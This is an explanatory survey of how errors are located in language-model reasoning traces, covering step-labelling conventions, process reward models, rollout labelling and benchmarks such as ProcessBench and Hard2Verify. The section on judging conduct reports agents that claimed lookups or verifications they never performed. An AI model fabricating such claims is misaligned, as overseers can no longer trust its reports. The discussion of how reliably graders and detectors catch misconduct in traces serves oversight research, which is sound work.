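# Finding the step that matters in a model's reasoning, and whether graders can read only that step

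## What counts as the step that matters

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The trace can include plans, recalled facts, calculations, doubts, abandoned attempts and checks of earlier results. Developers read traces to find out why a model failed and to produce training signals. Some researchers also want to use traces for oversight, hoping to find misbehaviour that isn't visible in the answer. A grader is the person or model that judges a trace.

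A trace has to be divided into steps before anyone can point to one of them, and there is no agreed unit. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) split traces into sentences in *Thought Anchors*. They argue that a sentence is more coherent than a single token (the word fragment that a model reads and writes) and less likely than a paragraph to combine several moves. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked the models to number their own steps. Another common shortcut is to split at blank lines, but Yang, He and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Beyond the First Error* because it breaks up connected thoughts and produces a great many fragments when traces are long. The choice of unit can change whether a reader finds an error. If a model gets a multiplication wrong in one sentence and right in the next, a reader who splits by sentence finds an erroneous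 step, while a reader who splits by paragraph may find only a paragraph that ends up correct.

Reading a whole trace or log takes a lot of time. The twenty traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, from a 14-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics questions, averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Logs of agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns, can be far longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, excluded seven logs longer than 200,000 characters on the grounds that no human or model reads such a log in one pass. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts mark the step that caused the failure in each of 184 agent runs. This took about 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes a run.

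Much of the text may also add little. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model writes about as much when its first step is already enough to reach the right answer as when its first step is wrong. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the reasoning up to the first candidate answer from the re-examination that follows. It finds that training on reflective text helps mainly by improving the first attempt and does little to help the model correct mistakes.

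A detector is any method that outputs the position of a suspected error. Detectors are appealing because they let the grader go straight to that position. Most are either process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to score each step or each partial trace for correctness, or critic models, which are general language models prompted to check a trace and name its first error. Both kinds depend on a prior decision about which step they should identify.

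### Four targets in one trace

Researchers have aimed at four different things under the heading of the step that matters, and the four can come apart in a trace of seven lines. A shop sells 12 boxes of 15 pens at 2 euros a pen, with 10% off. What does the order cost? The right answer is 324 euros. A model writes:

1. Count the pens, multiply by the price, then deal with the discount.
2. 12 × 15 = 170.
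3. Checking that: 12 × 15 is 180, so there are 180 pens.
4. 180 × 2 = 360 euros.
5. A discount like this needs an order above 400 euros.
6. So the stated 10% discount is not used.
7. The answer is 360 euros.

The first erroneous step is the earliest one that commits to a false claim or an invalid inference, even if the model corrects it one line later. Yeadon and colleagues labelled physics solutions by this rule. Their guide for annotators gives the example of a trace that uses a release height of 2*R* in step 2, where the problem says *R*, and then a wrong displacement in step 7 that determines the numerical answer. Step 2 gets the label. Under their rules, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim while trying it is. They chose the earliest false step so that annotators would not also have to judge which mistake caused the final answer, which is harder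 to do reliably.

An error is decisive if correcting it and regenerating the rest of the trace would change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues defined the term for teams of agents. Under their definition, a mistaken action in a failed run is decisive if the run would succeed once that action was replaced with a correct one, with earlier actions unchanged and later ones free to adjust. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, apply the idea to reasoning traces. They keep the steps before the suspect one, substitute a repaired step and let the model rewrite the rest. One such continuation, sampled from the model through to a final answer, is called a rollout.

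In the pen trace the decisive error is step 5, where the model invents a rule, but a definition can wrongly pick an earlier step. Read literally, the formula of Zhu and colleagues picks the earliest step for which *some* replacement leads to a right answer. Step 1 would qualify because a better plan ("each pen costs 1.80 after the discount") could replace it, although the plan as written contains no mistake. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by testing only mistakes, but step 2 is a mistake and could still be picked. If we correct it and regenerate the rest, the model may well reach 324 because it happens not to invent the rule this time. Step 2 would then be picked over step 5 because it comes earlier, although step 3 had already undone its harm. Since a single success may be luck, a fair test would compare the success rate after the correction with the success rate when the model continues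 from the uncorrected step.

Other work adds conditions that a reader can apply without any rollouts. The prompts in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) have the judging model check whether a later step fixed each candidate mistake and whether an unbroken causal path leads from the mistake to the failure. A later step fixed the mistake in step 2, and no such path leads from it to the failure. Step 5 qualifies because no later step fixes it and steps 6 and 7 depend on it. Correcting step 6 would also make the answer correct, but the labelling rule in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) chooses the step that introduced a mistake over later steps that only repeat or propagate it. *DeFA* (2026) also has a judging model consider whether a correct alternative was feasible at that step. One was feasible at step 5, because the question states the discount.

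The error first becomes visible at step 6. Step 5 reads like an ordinary term of sale, and a hurried reader could mistake it for part of the question. Step 6 sets aside a discount that the question grants, so anyone who remembers the question can see the conflict. A reader with the question open beside the trace, however, would catch the error at step 5.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how far apart these places lie in failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run they located the origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure, and compared it with the decisive step that human annotators had marked. The two coincided in 40 of the 88 runs. The origin came earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the marked step only acted on it. It came later in the remaining 11, and in most of those the human annotators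 had marked a real error that the agents later repaired, which is like choosing step 2 of the pen trace over step 5. The median distance from origin to symptom was 0.67 of the run. This somewhat overstates the gap, because their scheme places the symptom at the step where the failing output is issued as final or where the run ends. The proportions are also provisional, because a language model did all the annotation for the study without a human check of its agreement.

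Under the remaining definition, the step that matters is the sentence with the largest causal effect on the answer, whether or not it is a mistake. Researchers usually measure this effect by counterfactual importance, which is how much the distribution of final answers changes when the model replaces the sentence with one that has a different meaning and continues from there. The replacement is whatever else the model would have written, which may be no better than the original. A test for decisive errors substitutes a correct step, so the two tests can give different results.

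Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 70 of 100 rollouts from the plan in step 1 end at 360 euros, but only 5 of 100 do when the model starts from another plan, usually one that takes the 10% off straight away. Suppose also that a model that has reached 360 in step 4 is strongly inclined to drop the discount. If it doesn't write the 400-euro rule in step 5, it usually writes another excuse, and 80 of 100 rollouts still end at 360. Step 1 then changes the answers far more than step 5 does, even though step 5 is the decisive error and step 1 is not at fault. This pattern is plausible, since Bogdan and colleagues found higher counterfactual importance in sentences in which the model plans, or expresses doubt and turns back, than in sentences in which it recalls facts or computes.

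### Why partial traces carry the labels

In most data for training PRMs, the labels identify the first erroneous step because, by convention, each label applies to all the reasoning up to a given step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this convention. A trace is a question followed by a series of steps, and a partial trace, or prefix, is the question with the steps up to step *t*. The label *y*(*t*) is 1 if that partial trace contains an error and 0 otherwise. Adding steps cannot remove an error from text that already contains one, so once the label is 1 it stays 1, which means *y*(*t*+1) ≥ *y*(*t*).

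Annotators do not label steps one at a time because a step's correctness becomes hard to define after a mistake. If the model had missed its slip, step 4 would have read 170 × 2 = 340, which is correct multiplication but gives the wrong total. Annotators could argue for either label on that step, but the partial trace up to that line clearly contains an error. The convention also saves work, because the position of the first error determines every label in the trace, so an annotator can stop reading after finding it.

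It works well for short, linear solutions in which mistakes are never corrected. On the pen trace, it gives steps 3 and 4, a successful repair and a correct multiplication, the same mark as the invented rule. Yang and colleagues propose two rules for such traces. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it counts as wrong. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct.

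| Step of the pen trace | Partial-trace label | Label under propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | correct | correct |
| 2. 12 × 15 = 170 | wrong | wrong |
| 3. Correction to 180 | wrong | correct |
| 4. 360 euros | wrong | correct |
| 5. Invented rule | wrong | wrong |
| 6. Discount unused | wrong | wrong |
| 7. Answer 360 | wrong | wrong |

The misfit shows up in trained models. Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions that reach the right answer, one with no errors and one in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. They used three openly available PRMs to judge whether the solutions were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was right on 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 93% to 59%, and MathShepherd-PRM-7B from 79% to 27%. These lower scores are failures only if a repaired solution counts as correct.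 If the goal is to find the first erroneous step, a PRM is right to flag a self-corrected solution.

Jia and colleagues, who keep the partial-trace convention for their own training, suggest another way to judge traces that backtrack, which is to remove whatever the model has retracted and judge only the derivation that remains. After step 3 of the pen trace, the claim about 170 is gone and the remaining derivation is free of errors, but after step 5 it contains an error again. They offer this as a conceptual extension and report no experiment on it.

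Both remedies depend on recognising true corrections, which is harder than the pen trace makes it look. *FoE* (2026) sorts models' responses to errors in their own traces into true corrections, fake corrections and refusals to correct. Within the first solution in a trace, 67.1% were true corrections. In later solutions, 64.2% were fake, 31.1% were refusals and under 5% were true corrections. A labelling scheme that treated an error as corrected whenever the model wrote "wait, let me check" would therefore miss many errors that remain.

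### Which target for which purpose

When solutions don't go back to correct earlier steps, the first erroneous step is the natural target for training a process reward model (PRM), because its definition does not depend on what a model might have written next. When solutions do correct themselves, the labels need to be able to return to "correct" after an error, or the PRM learns to penalise corrections.

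An engineer debugging a model needs to find the decisive error, because fixing the arithmetic in step 2 does not change the model's tendency to make up conditions of sale. Testing every step with fresh rollouts takes more computation as traces get longer, so Zhu and colleagues compare a failed trace with a successful one on the same question and test mainly where the two diverge.

None of the four is a neat fit for judging conduct, that is, deciding whether a model reasoned honestly and within its instructions. A decisive error exists only where the outcome was bad, but misconduct can end in an acceptable answer. Among 237 physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues found 24 with a right answer and an error in the reasoning. Eight of those errors were exploratory or later repaired, seven concerned side claims, seven were slips that did not affect the answer, and only two undermined the argument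 itself. A search for decisive errors would return nothing on any of the 24. A search for the first erroneous step would cover them, but it misses whatever comes later. In the pen trace, it finds an honest slip and misses the fabrication. The trouble began with a fabrication in 25 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined: an agent asserted something it had never observed, such as a lookup or a verification it had not performed, or passed a made-up placeholder to a tool. A search for influential sentences can also miss misconduct, since a sentence can be improper and have no effect on the answer. Someone who judges conduct needs every unsupported claim, and probably the influential sentences as well, to see what the model was acting on.

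Suppose a grader reads only one flagged step of the pen trace. Step 2 shows a slip, but only step 3 shows that the model caught it. Step 5 looks like a fact about the shop unless the grader also has the question. Step 1 looks fine, and it is. Each of these steps is the correct one to flag for some target, but in each case the verdict depends on text outside the flagged step. This raises the question of when a grader can skip the unflagged steps.

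## Marking the first error and scoring a detector

A grader can skip the unflagged steps only if the detector usually flags the right one. To measure how often it does, researchers need traces in which people have marked the first error, and a rule for scoring the detector against those marks. Marking takes a lot of expert time, and small differences in the scoring rule change what a score means.

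### Early step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, a training set that later work still uses. It holds about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. Labellers marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (for example, a poor suggestion that is still technically valid). The team used labels only up to the first incorrect step, which is all the partial-trace convention requires.

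Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current best PRM had rated highly, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. This uses labelling time well but skews the sample. PRM800K also wasn't meant for testing localisation. To evaluate their PRMs, they had each one pick one solution out of many and checked its final answer. The best PRM picked a right answer for 78.2% of the test problems. A PRM can do well at this without locating errors precisely, because it only has to rank a sound solution above a flawed one. For testing localisation, PRM800K has only 90 complete solutions by the count of Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, because the solutions in the later part of its test set stop at the first error.

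Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, directly tested whether models can locate the first mistake in a reasoning trace. They collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five artificial tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or following objects as people swap them. They chose tasks in which a mistake is hard to dispute, and annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks that people labelled (a program labelled most of the fifth). GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, still identified the exact step of the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.87% of traces.

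They then tested correction separately by cutting PaLM 2's trace just before the marked mistake, sampling new versions of that step until one differed from the original, and letting the model finish. Depending on the task, 18% to 44% of the wrong answers became right, compared with 5% to 22% when they cut at a random step. Some originally right answers became wrong, as many as 11% on one task.

When PaLM 2 was given another try at the location of the error, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. It was the only model whose corrections Tyen and colleagues tested, and the procedure never told it that it had made a mistake. The common summary of this work, that models can fix errors but can't find them, therefore slightly overstates how well they fix them. Retrying at the error still repaired between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many answers as retrying at a random step. In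 a simulation with detectors of varying accuracy, the gains exceeded the losses on most tasks once the detector was right about 60% to 70% of the time, which is more often than GPT-4 was.

### How ProcessBench was built

ProcessBench applies the same task to harder mathematics, with far more varied solutions. Each of its 3,400 cases has a problem, a step-by-step solution and the position of the earliest error, if there is one. Zheng and colleagues took the problems from the public test sets of GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, and of MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which have competition and olympiad problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions.

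These models break their text into paragraphs in very different ways, so the team removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones at logical points. This altered the content in under 0.5% of cases, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer changed. They then chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three collections.

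The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, and the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution independently. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three marked the same location. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution, which accounts for most of the roughly 30% it discarded. It also discarded a few solutions that had wrong answers but in which the experts found no error.

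Discarding 30% of the solutions makes the labels cleaner and the test easier. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from particularly hard problems. A ProcessBench score therefore applies only to traces where most experts can agree on the location of the first error.

In one published case, the problem is to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The first step of the solution recalls that the cosine repeats every 360°, and the second subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. Both are correct. The third step claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two have opposite signs. The solution goes on to get cos 28°, but the correct value of *n* is 152. The label is 2 because the steps are numbered from 0. A detector has to output that number exactly. It outputs −1 when it finds every step correct.

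Annotators counted wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts as errors. They counted a missing justification only if it affected the validity of the solution. Other data sets are stricter. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a detector whose training labels mark the first step that isn't justified, even if the step is true. Across three successive versions of the detector, the number of flags that came before the ProcessBench label rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference between the two labelling conventions explains most of the detector's shortfall on ProcessBench, but adds that nobody has tested this. If the explanation is right, a stricter annotator would accept some of the flags that ProcessBench counts as misplaced.

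The finished set contains 2,221 solutions with an error and 1,179 without. Many solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Among solutions with a right answer, the experts found an error in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A detector that only checks the final answer would therefore miss the errors in about half of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

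Critic models can output the step number directly, but for a PRM someone has to choose the score below which a step counts as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 and marks the first step that scores below it as the error. For the two PRMs that needed a threshold, Zheng and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest F1 on the GSM8K part of the test set, which gives those models a slight advantage there.

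### What the F1 measures

The headline score on ProcessBench combines two accuracies. Let *a* be the share of erroneous traces for which the detector outputs exactly the right step, and *b* the share of correct traces that it passes. The score, which Zheng and colleagues call F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A detector that marks every trace as correct has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so its ordinary average is 0.5 but its F1 is 0. A detector that flags an error in every trace also has an F1 of 0, however accurately it locates the real errors.

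Suppose a test set has 60 erroneous traces and 40 correct ones. The detector locates the error exactly in 42 of the erroneous traces and flags no error in 36 of the correct ones. Then *a* = 42/60 = 0.7, *b* = 36/40 = 0.9, and F1 = 2 × 0.7 × 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.79. In the other 18 erroneous traces, the detector either flags nothing or flags the wrong step, and F1 is the same in both cases.

If the detector left all 18 traces unflagged, a third of the 54 traces it passed contain an error, so a grader should worry about the traces it passes. If it flagged the wrong step in all 18, every trace it passed is sound, but 22 of its 64 flags (these 18 and the 4 false alarms) send the grader to a step that is not the first error, so the grader should read the steps around the flag.

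Looser scoring rules help to separate these cases. Exact scoring accepts only the marked step. Scoring within one step also accepts its neighbours, and any-error scoring accepts a flag anywhere in an erroneous trace, so it measures detection and ignores location. Suppose that of the 18 traces, 6 have a flag one step away from the error, 8 have a flag further off and 4 have no flag. The detector still passes 36 of the 40 correct traces, so only *a* changes:

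| Scoring rule | Erroneous traces that count as right | *a* | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 42 of 60 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Within one step | 48 of 60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Any error | 56 of 60 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Papers use the name F1 for different measures. In most of machine learning it means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of items deserving a flag that got one). *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the ProcessBench formula but calls it balanced F1 to avoid confusion. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports a version closer to the usual meaning, with precision and recall on the *correct* traces. Its published numbers are consistent with counting an erroneous trace with a misplaced flag as one the detector passed. On the example above, this gives a precision of 36/54, a recall of 36/40 and an exact F1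 of 0.77 instead of 0.79. The gap can be wider on real data, so comparisons between papers need to account for it.

### Scores on ProcessBench

When Zheng and colleagues published the set in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had the best score, 87.9. The open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The PRMs did worse. The best one, which the team had trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5. The best PRM released by others, Skywork-PRM-7B, scored 42.1. It did reasonably well on grade-school problems (70.8) but fell to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while o1-mini fell only from 93.2 to 82.4.

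A year later, Wu and colleagues tested newer models under all three scoring rules as part of their work on a verifier that reads summarised traces. The scores below use their version of F1. They had each model judge every trace eight times without seeing the standard answer, and took the majority verdict.

| Model | Exact F1 | Within-one-step F1 | Any-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.3 | 86.6 | 94.2 |
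| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 79.9 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 79.3 | 85.8 | 94.1 |
| OPV-32B | 76.8 | 84.1 | 93.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.6 | 80.5 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 73.2 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 69.8 | 77.2 | 88.4 |

Five of the seven have an any-error F1 above 90, so Wu and colleagues call ProcessBench saturated. They attribute this to the models that wrote the solutions, which answer without long reasoning beforehand. Such models tend to make elementary mistakes, whereas newer reasoning models make subtler ones. They add that every problem in the set has a definite, checkable answer, which makes the solutions easier to judge than proofs.

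Wu and colleagues report accuracies beside the F1 scores. gpt-oss-120b was right on 84.7% of all traces under exact scoring and 96.2% under any-error scoring. The difference of 11.5 points consists of erroneous traces in which the model flagged the wrong step. If the figures pool all 3,400 traces, these are about 18% of the erroneous ones. About half of the misplaced flags were one step away from the marked error, so a grader who also read the steps on either side of the flag would have found it.

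From the published figures, the model seems to have passed about 90% of the correct traces, located about 82% of the errors exactly, and left about 1% or fewer of the erroneous traces unflagged. If so, almost all its mistakes under any-error scoring were false alarms. Its exact F1 would be about 86 under Zheng and colleagues' formula, so the scores near 80 do not mean that the best detectors had got worse since o1-mini scored 87.9. By late 2025, detection had saturated on fairly easy errors, but localisation had not. Part of the remaining gap in localisation may come from the labels.

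Showing the models the standard answer barely helped, and some scored lower with it. The exact F1 of gpt-oss-120b fell from 80.3 to 78.8, and that of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell by almost 13 points. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing models on students' wrong solutions.

Researchers still use ProcessBench in 2026, mainly to compare ways of training PRMs. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a PRM on the PRM800K solutions without the labels. It located first errors up to 15 points more accurately than the same base model used directly as a judge. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, reports a gain of 9.2% over an ordinary supervised PRM trained in the same setting, but finds that the older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM,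 which had much more step-level training data, is still stronger overall. ProcessBench suits these comparisons because the traces stay fixed while the training varies. The comparisons don't measure how well a detector would do on the output of a current reasoning model.

### Harder test sets

Three later sets try to be more demanding, each in a different way. PRMBench, from early 2025, requires a verdict on every step instead of only the first error. Its examples are correct solutions from PRM800K into which a language model inserted mistakes. This makes the errors easy to locate, but Pandit and colleagues object that inserted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own. PRMBench contains neither long traces nor the work of recent models, so a high score on it would be little evidence that a detector works on either.

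DeltaBench, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,236 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, many times the length of a typical ProcessBench solution. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, one for each sub-task, with an average of 16 sections per trace. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then marked each section as correct or erroneous.

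A detector has to find *all* the erroneous sections. He and colleagues compute an ordinary F1 from precision and recall on those sections for each trace, then average it over the traces. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, at 40.8. It found 57% of the erroneous sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were erroneous. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 29.2. Reasoning models had no advantage, and o1-preview scored 27.0. Critic models also got worse as traces grew from about 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000.

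These numbers can't be compared directly with the much better ones for ProcessBench. Finding every error is harder than finding the first, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The team also selected traces that were likely to contain errors before sending them to annotators, so DeltaBench is a better test of whether a detector finds errors than of whether it avoids flagging sound traces.

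One of its results bears on partial reading. He and colleagues ranked the sections of each trace by PRM score. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the lowest-scored section was erroneous in 49% of traces. The five lowest-scored sections contained, on average, 83% of the erroneous ones (counting at most five per trace). A grader who read only the lowest-scored section would therefore miss an error about half the time. Reading the lowest five would catch most of the errors, but five is nearly a third of the sections in a trace of average length.

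Hard2Verify uses stronger models and harder problems. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write exam-style proofs in numbered steps. After filtering, 200 proofs with 1,860 steps remained. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking the steps, with three rounds of review. To count as correct, a step had to be true and properly justified, and it could not rely on an earlier mistake. More than three quarters of the cases are open-ended, so a detector can't simply compare an answer with one it remembers.

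GPT-5 had the best first-error score, a balanced F1 of 69.7. It reached 75.7 when the researchers had it label every step and took the first one it labelled as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 and 62.8 by the same two methods. Detectors that had respectable scores on ProcessBench did much worse here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weakest critics labelled nearly every step as correct. These scores are from October 2025, and newer models may well do better.

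Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as performing below random guessing, but this is too harsh. They assume a random guesser is right half the time on both kinds of proof, which makes sense for a yes-or-no verdict but not for locating an error. With about nine steps to a proof, a detector that guessed at random whether there was an error, and then picked a step at random, would get an F1 of only about 10.

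GPT-5's results show the same pattern as gpt-oss-120b's on ProcessBench. The published averages for GPT-5's step-by-step labels imply that it flagged an error in about 94% of the flawed proofs, but put its first flag on the right step in only about 68%. So in roughly a quarter of the flawed proofs, the best detector of the group flagged an error but put its first flag on the wrong step. It also raised a false alarm on about 14% of the sound proofs.

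The proofs in Hard2Verify were written up after the models had finished thinking, so they omit the abandoned attempts and corrections that fill a reasoning trace. DeltaBench includes these, but its traces come from models of early 2025. A grader who wants to read only the flagged steps of a long trace from a recent model would have to extrapolate from both benchmarks, or have experts mark a sample of the traces to be graded and score the detector on those.

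## How models are trained and prompted to find the first error

A few hundred expert-marked traces are enough to test a detector, but training one usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled traces. Paying people to read that many is very expensive, so a lot of PRM research has been about producing step labels in other ways.

### Sources of step labels

For *AutoPRM* (2024), human annotators read the question, the standard solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a significant error. A step had a significant error if its reasoning was incorrect or if the right solution could no longer be reached without revising it. This mark determined all the step labels, as under the partial-trace convention.

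Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels and kept roughly 800,000 of them for PRM800K. They dropped labels used for quality control and labels on steps a labeller could not finish. They accepted only labellers who agreed with the team's own labels at least 75% of the time.

Rollout labelling can be done without readers if the problems have known answers. A model samples several completions of each partial trace. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. A hard label marks the partial trace as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer and as wrong if none do. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) sampled eight completions per step from LLemma-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Even at five steps per solution, that comes to more than 17 million completions.

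Most of those completions are unnecessary if the aim is only to find the first error. Suppose that some completions succeed from every sound partial trace and none succeed once the error is in the text. The success rate then collapses at the error and stays at zero, so a binary search can find the spot. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced this approach under the name OmegaPRM. Here is how the search would go on a 16-step trace that ends in a wrong answer and has its first error at step 11 (the counts are invented):

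| Test | Partial trace | Right answers out of 8 | Where the error must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 1–8 | 5 | Steps 9–16 |
| 2 | Steps 1–12 | 0 | Steps 9–12 |
| 3 | Steps 1–10 | 3 | Steps 11–12 |
| 4 | Steps 1–11 | 0 | Step 11 |

The search takes 32 completions, compared with 128 for testing all 16 partial traces and 88 for testing them in order until the success rate collapses. The difference grows with the length of the trace. For a trace of 144 sentences, the average in Bogdan and colleagues' sample, the search would take eight tests instead of 144, or 64 completions instead of 1,152.

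OmegaPRM keeps the completions from its binary searches in a tree, whereas plain binary search discards them. Each node is the question with the steps so far, and each branch is a possible next step. A completion from one search can then serve as the trace for another, and Monte Carlo tree search, a standard algorithm, picks which completion to examine next.

### Where rollout labels go wrong

The success rate often doesn't collapse exactly at the error, because a strong model can notice a wrong step and recover. Suppose 5% of completions from an erroneous partial trace reach the right answer. The chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, and in those cases the hard label is "correct". In the search above, one successful completion at the second test would have sent the search to steps 13–16, and it would never have tested step 11.

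The opposite mistake is to label a correct step wrong because the model is too weak to finish from it. If completions from a sound partial trace succeed 20% of the time, all eight sampled completions will fail about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and the step will be labelled "wrong". Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Save the Good Prefix*, using questions from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. On 8 of the 30 questions, their model failed in all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from the sound opening of one of those attempts. If those 32 attempts had been rollouts for a hard label, the question alone would have been labelled an error, before the model had written any steps.

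Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran into these problems while building PRMs for Alibaba's Qwen models. They argue that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas the rollout success rate estimates how likely the solver is to reach the right answer later. Reinforcement learning researchers call a model that makes this estimate a value model. On the pen trace, a value model would be right to give step 2 a high score, because a solver who checks the multiplication can still reach 324 euros, but a first-error detector has to flag that step.

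Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on four sets of labels and tested them on ProcessBench to see how much the source of the labels matters. The model judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which they prompted to check every step.

| Labels | Training examples | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 over all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
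| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, the same 860,000 | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels. The judge's labels led to scores about six points higher on average than the rollout labels, although the rollout labels did better on grade-school problems. Human labels gave the best result with the smallest set, but they were for different solutions, which may explain some of the advantage.

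The accuracies behind the F1 scores fit the explanation about weak solvers. The PRM trained on the team's own rollouts passed 91% of the correct traces on GSM8K but only 54% on Omni-MATH, where a model often fails even from a sound step. The PRM trained on the judge's labels passed 95% of the correct traces on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data also passed 95% of those traces but located only 4% of the errors, possibly because a model can reach the right answer even after a wrong step.

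Zhang and colleagues found that these differences don't show up in best-of-N, the test Lightman and colleagues had used, where a PRM picks one solution from several. The PRM trained on the team's own rollouts did best of the four, picking a right answer 65.9% of the time on average, followed by those trained on the judge's labels (65.3%) and on human labels (64.9%). These three ranked in the reverse order on ProcessBench. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data came last in both tests, with 64.3% on best-of-N. Taking the most common answer beat all four, at 66.2%. Best-of-N counts a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning as a good pick, so it penalises a PRM that detects the fault. On ProcessBench traces of that kind, the PRM trained on human labels located 38% of the errors on average, and the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located under 4%.

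Several openly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such PRMs have shifted towards judging the answer instead of the steps. A grader directed to the lowest-scored step would often read the final step.

To fix this, they label every solution both by rollouts and with the model judge, and keep it only if the two agree on where the error is. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. In this experiment, the PRM trained on the filtered solutions did far better than the one trained on all the rollout labels, but only about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels, which used more data. The two PRMs that the team released, which were also trained on filtered data, score much higher, at 73.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter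 model. Much of that gain probably comes from more data, since in a related experiment they filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million.

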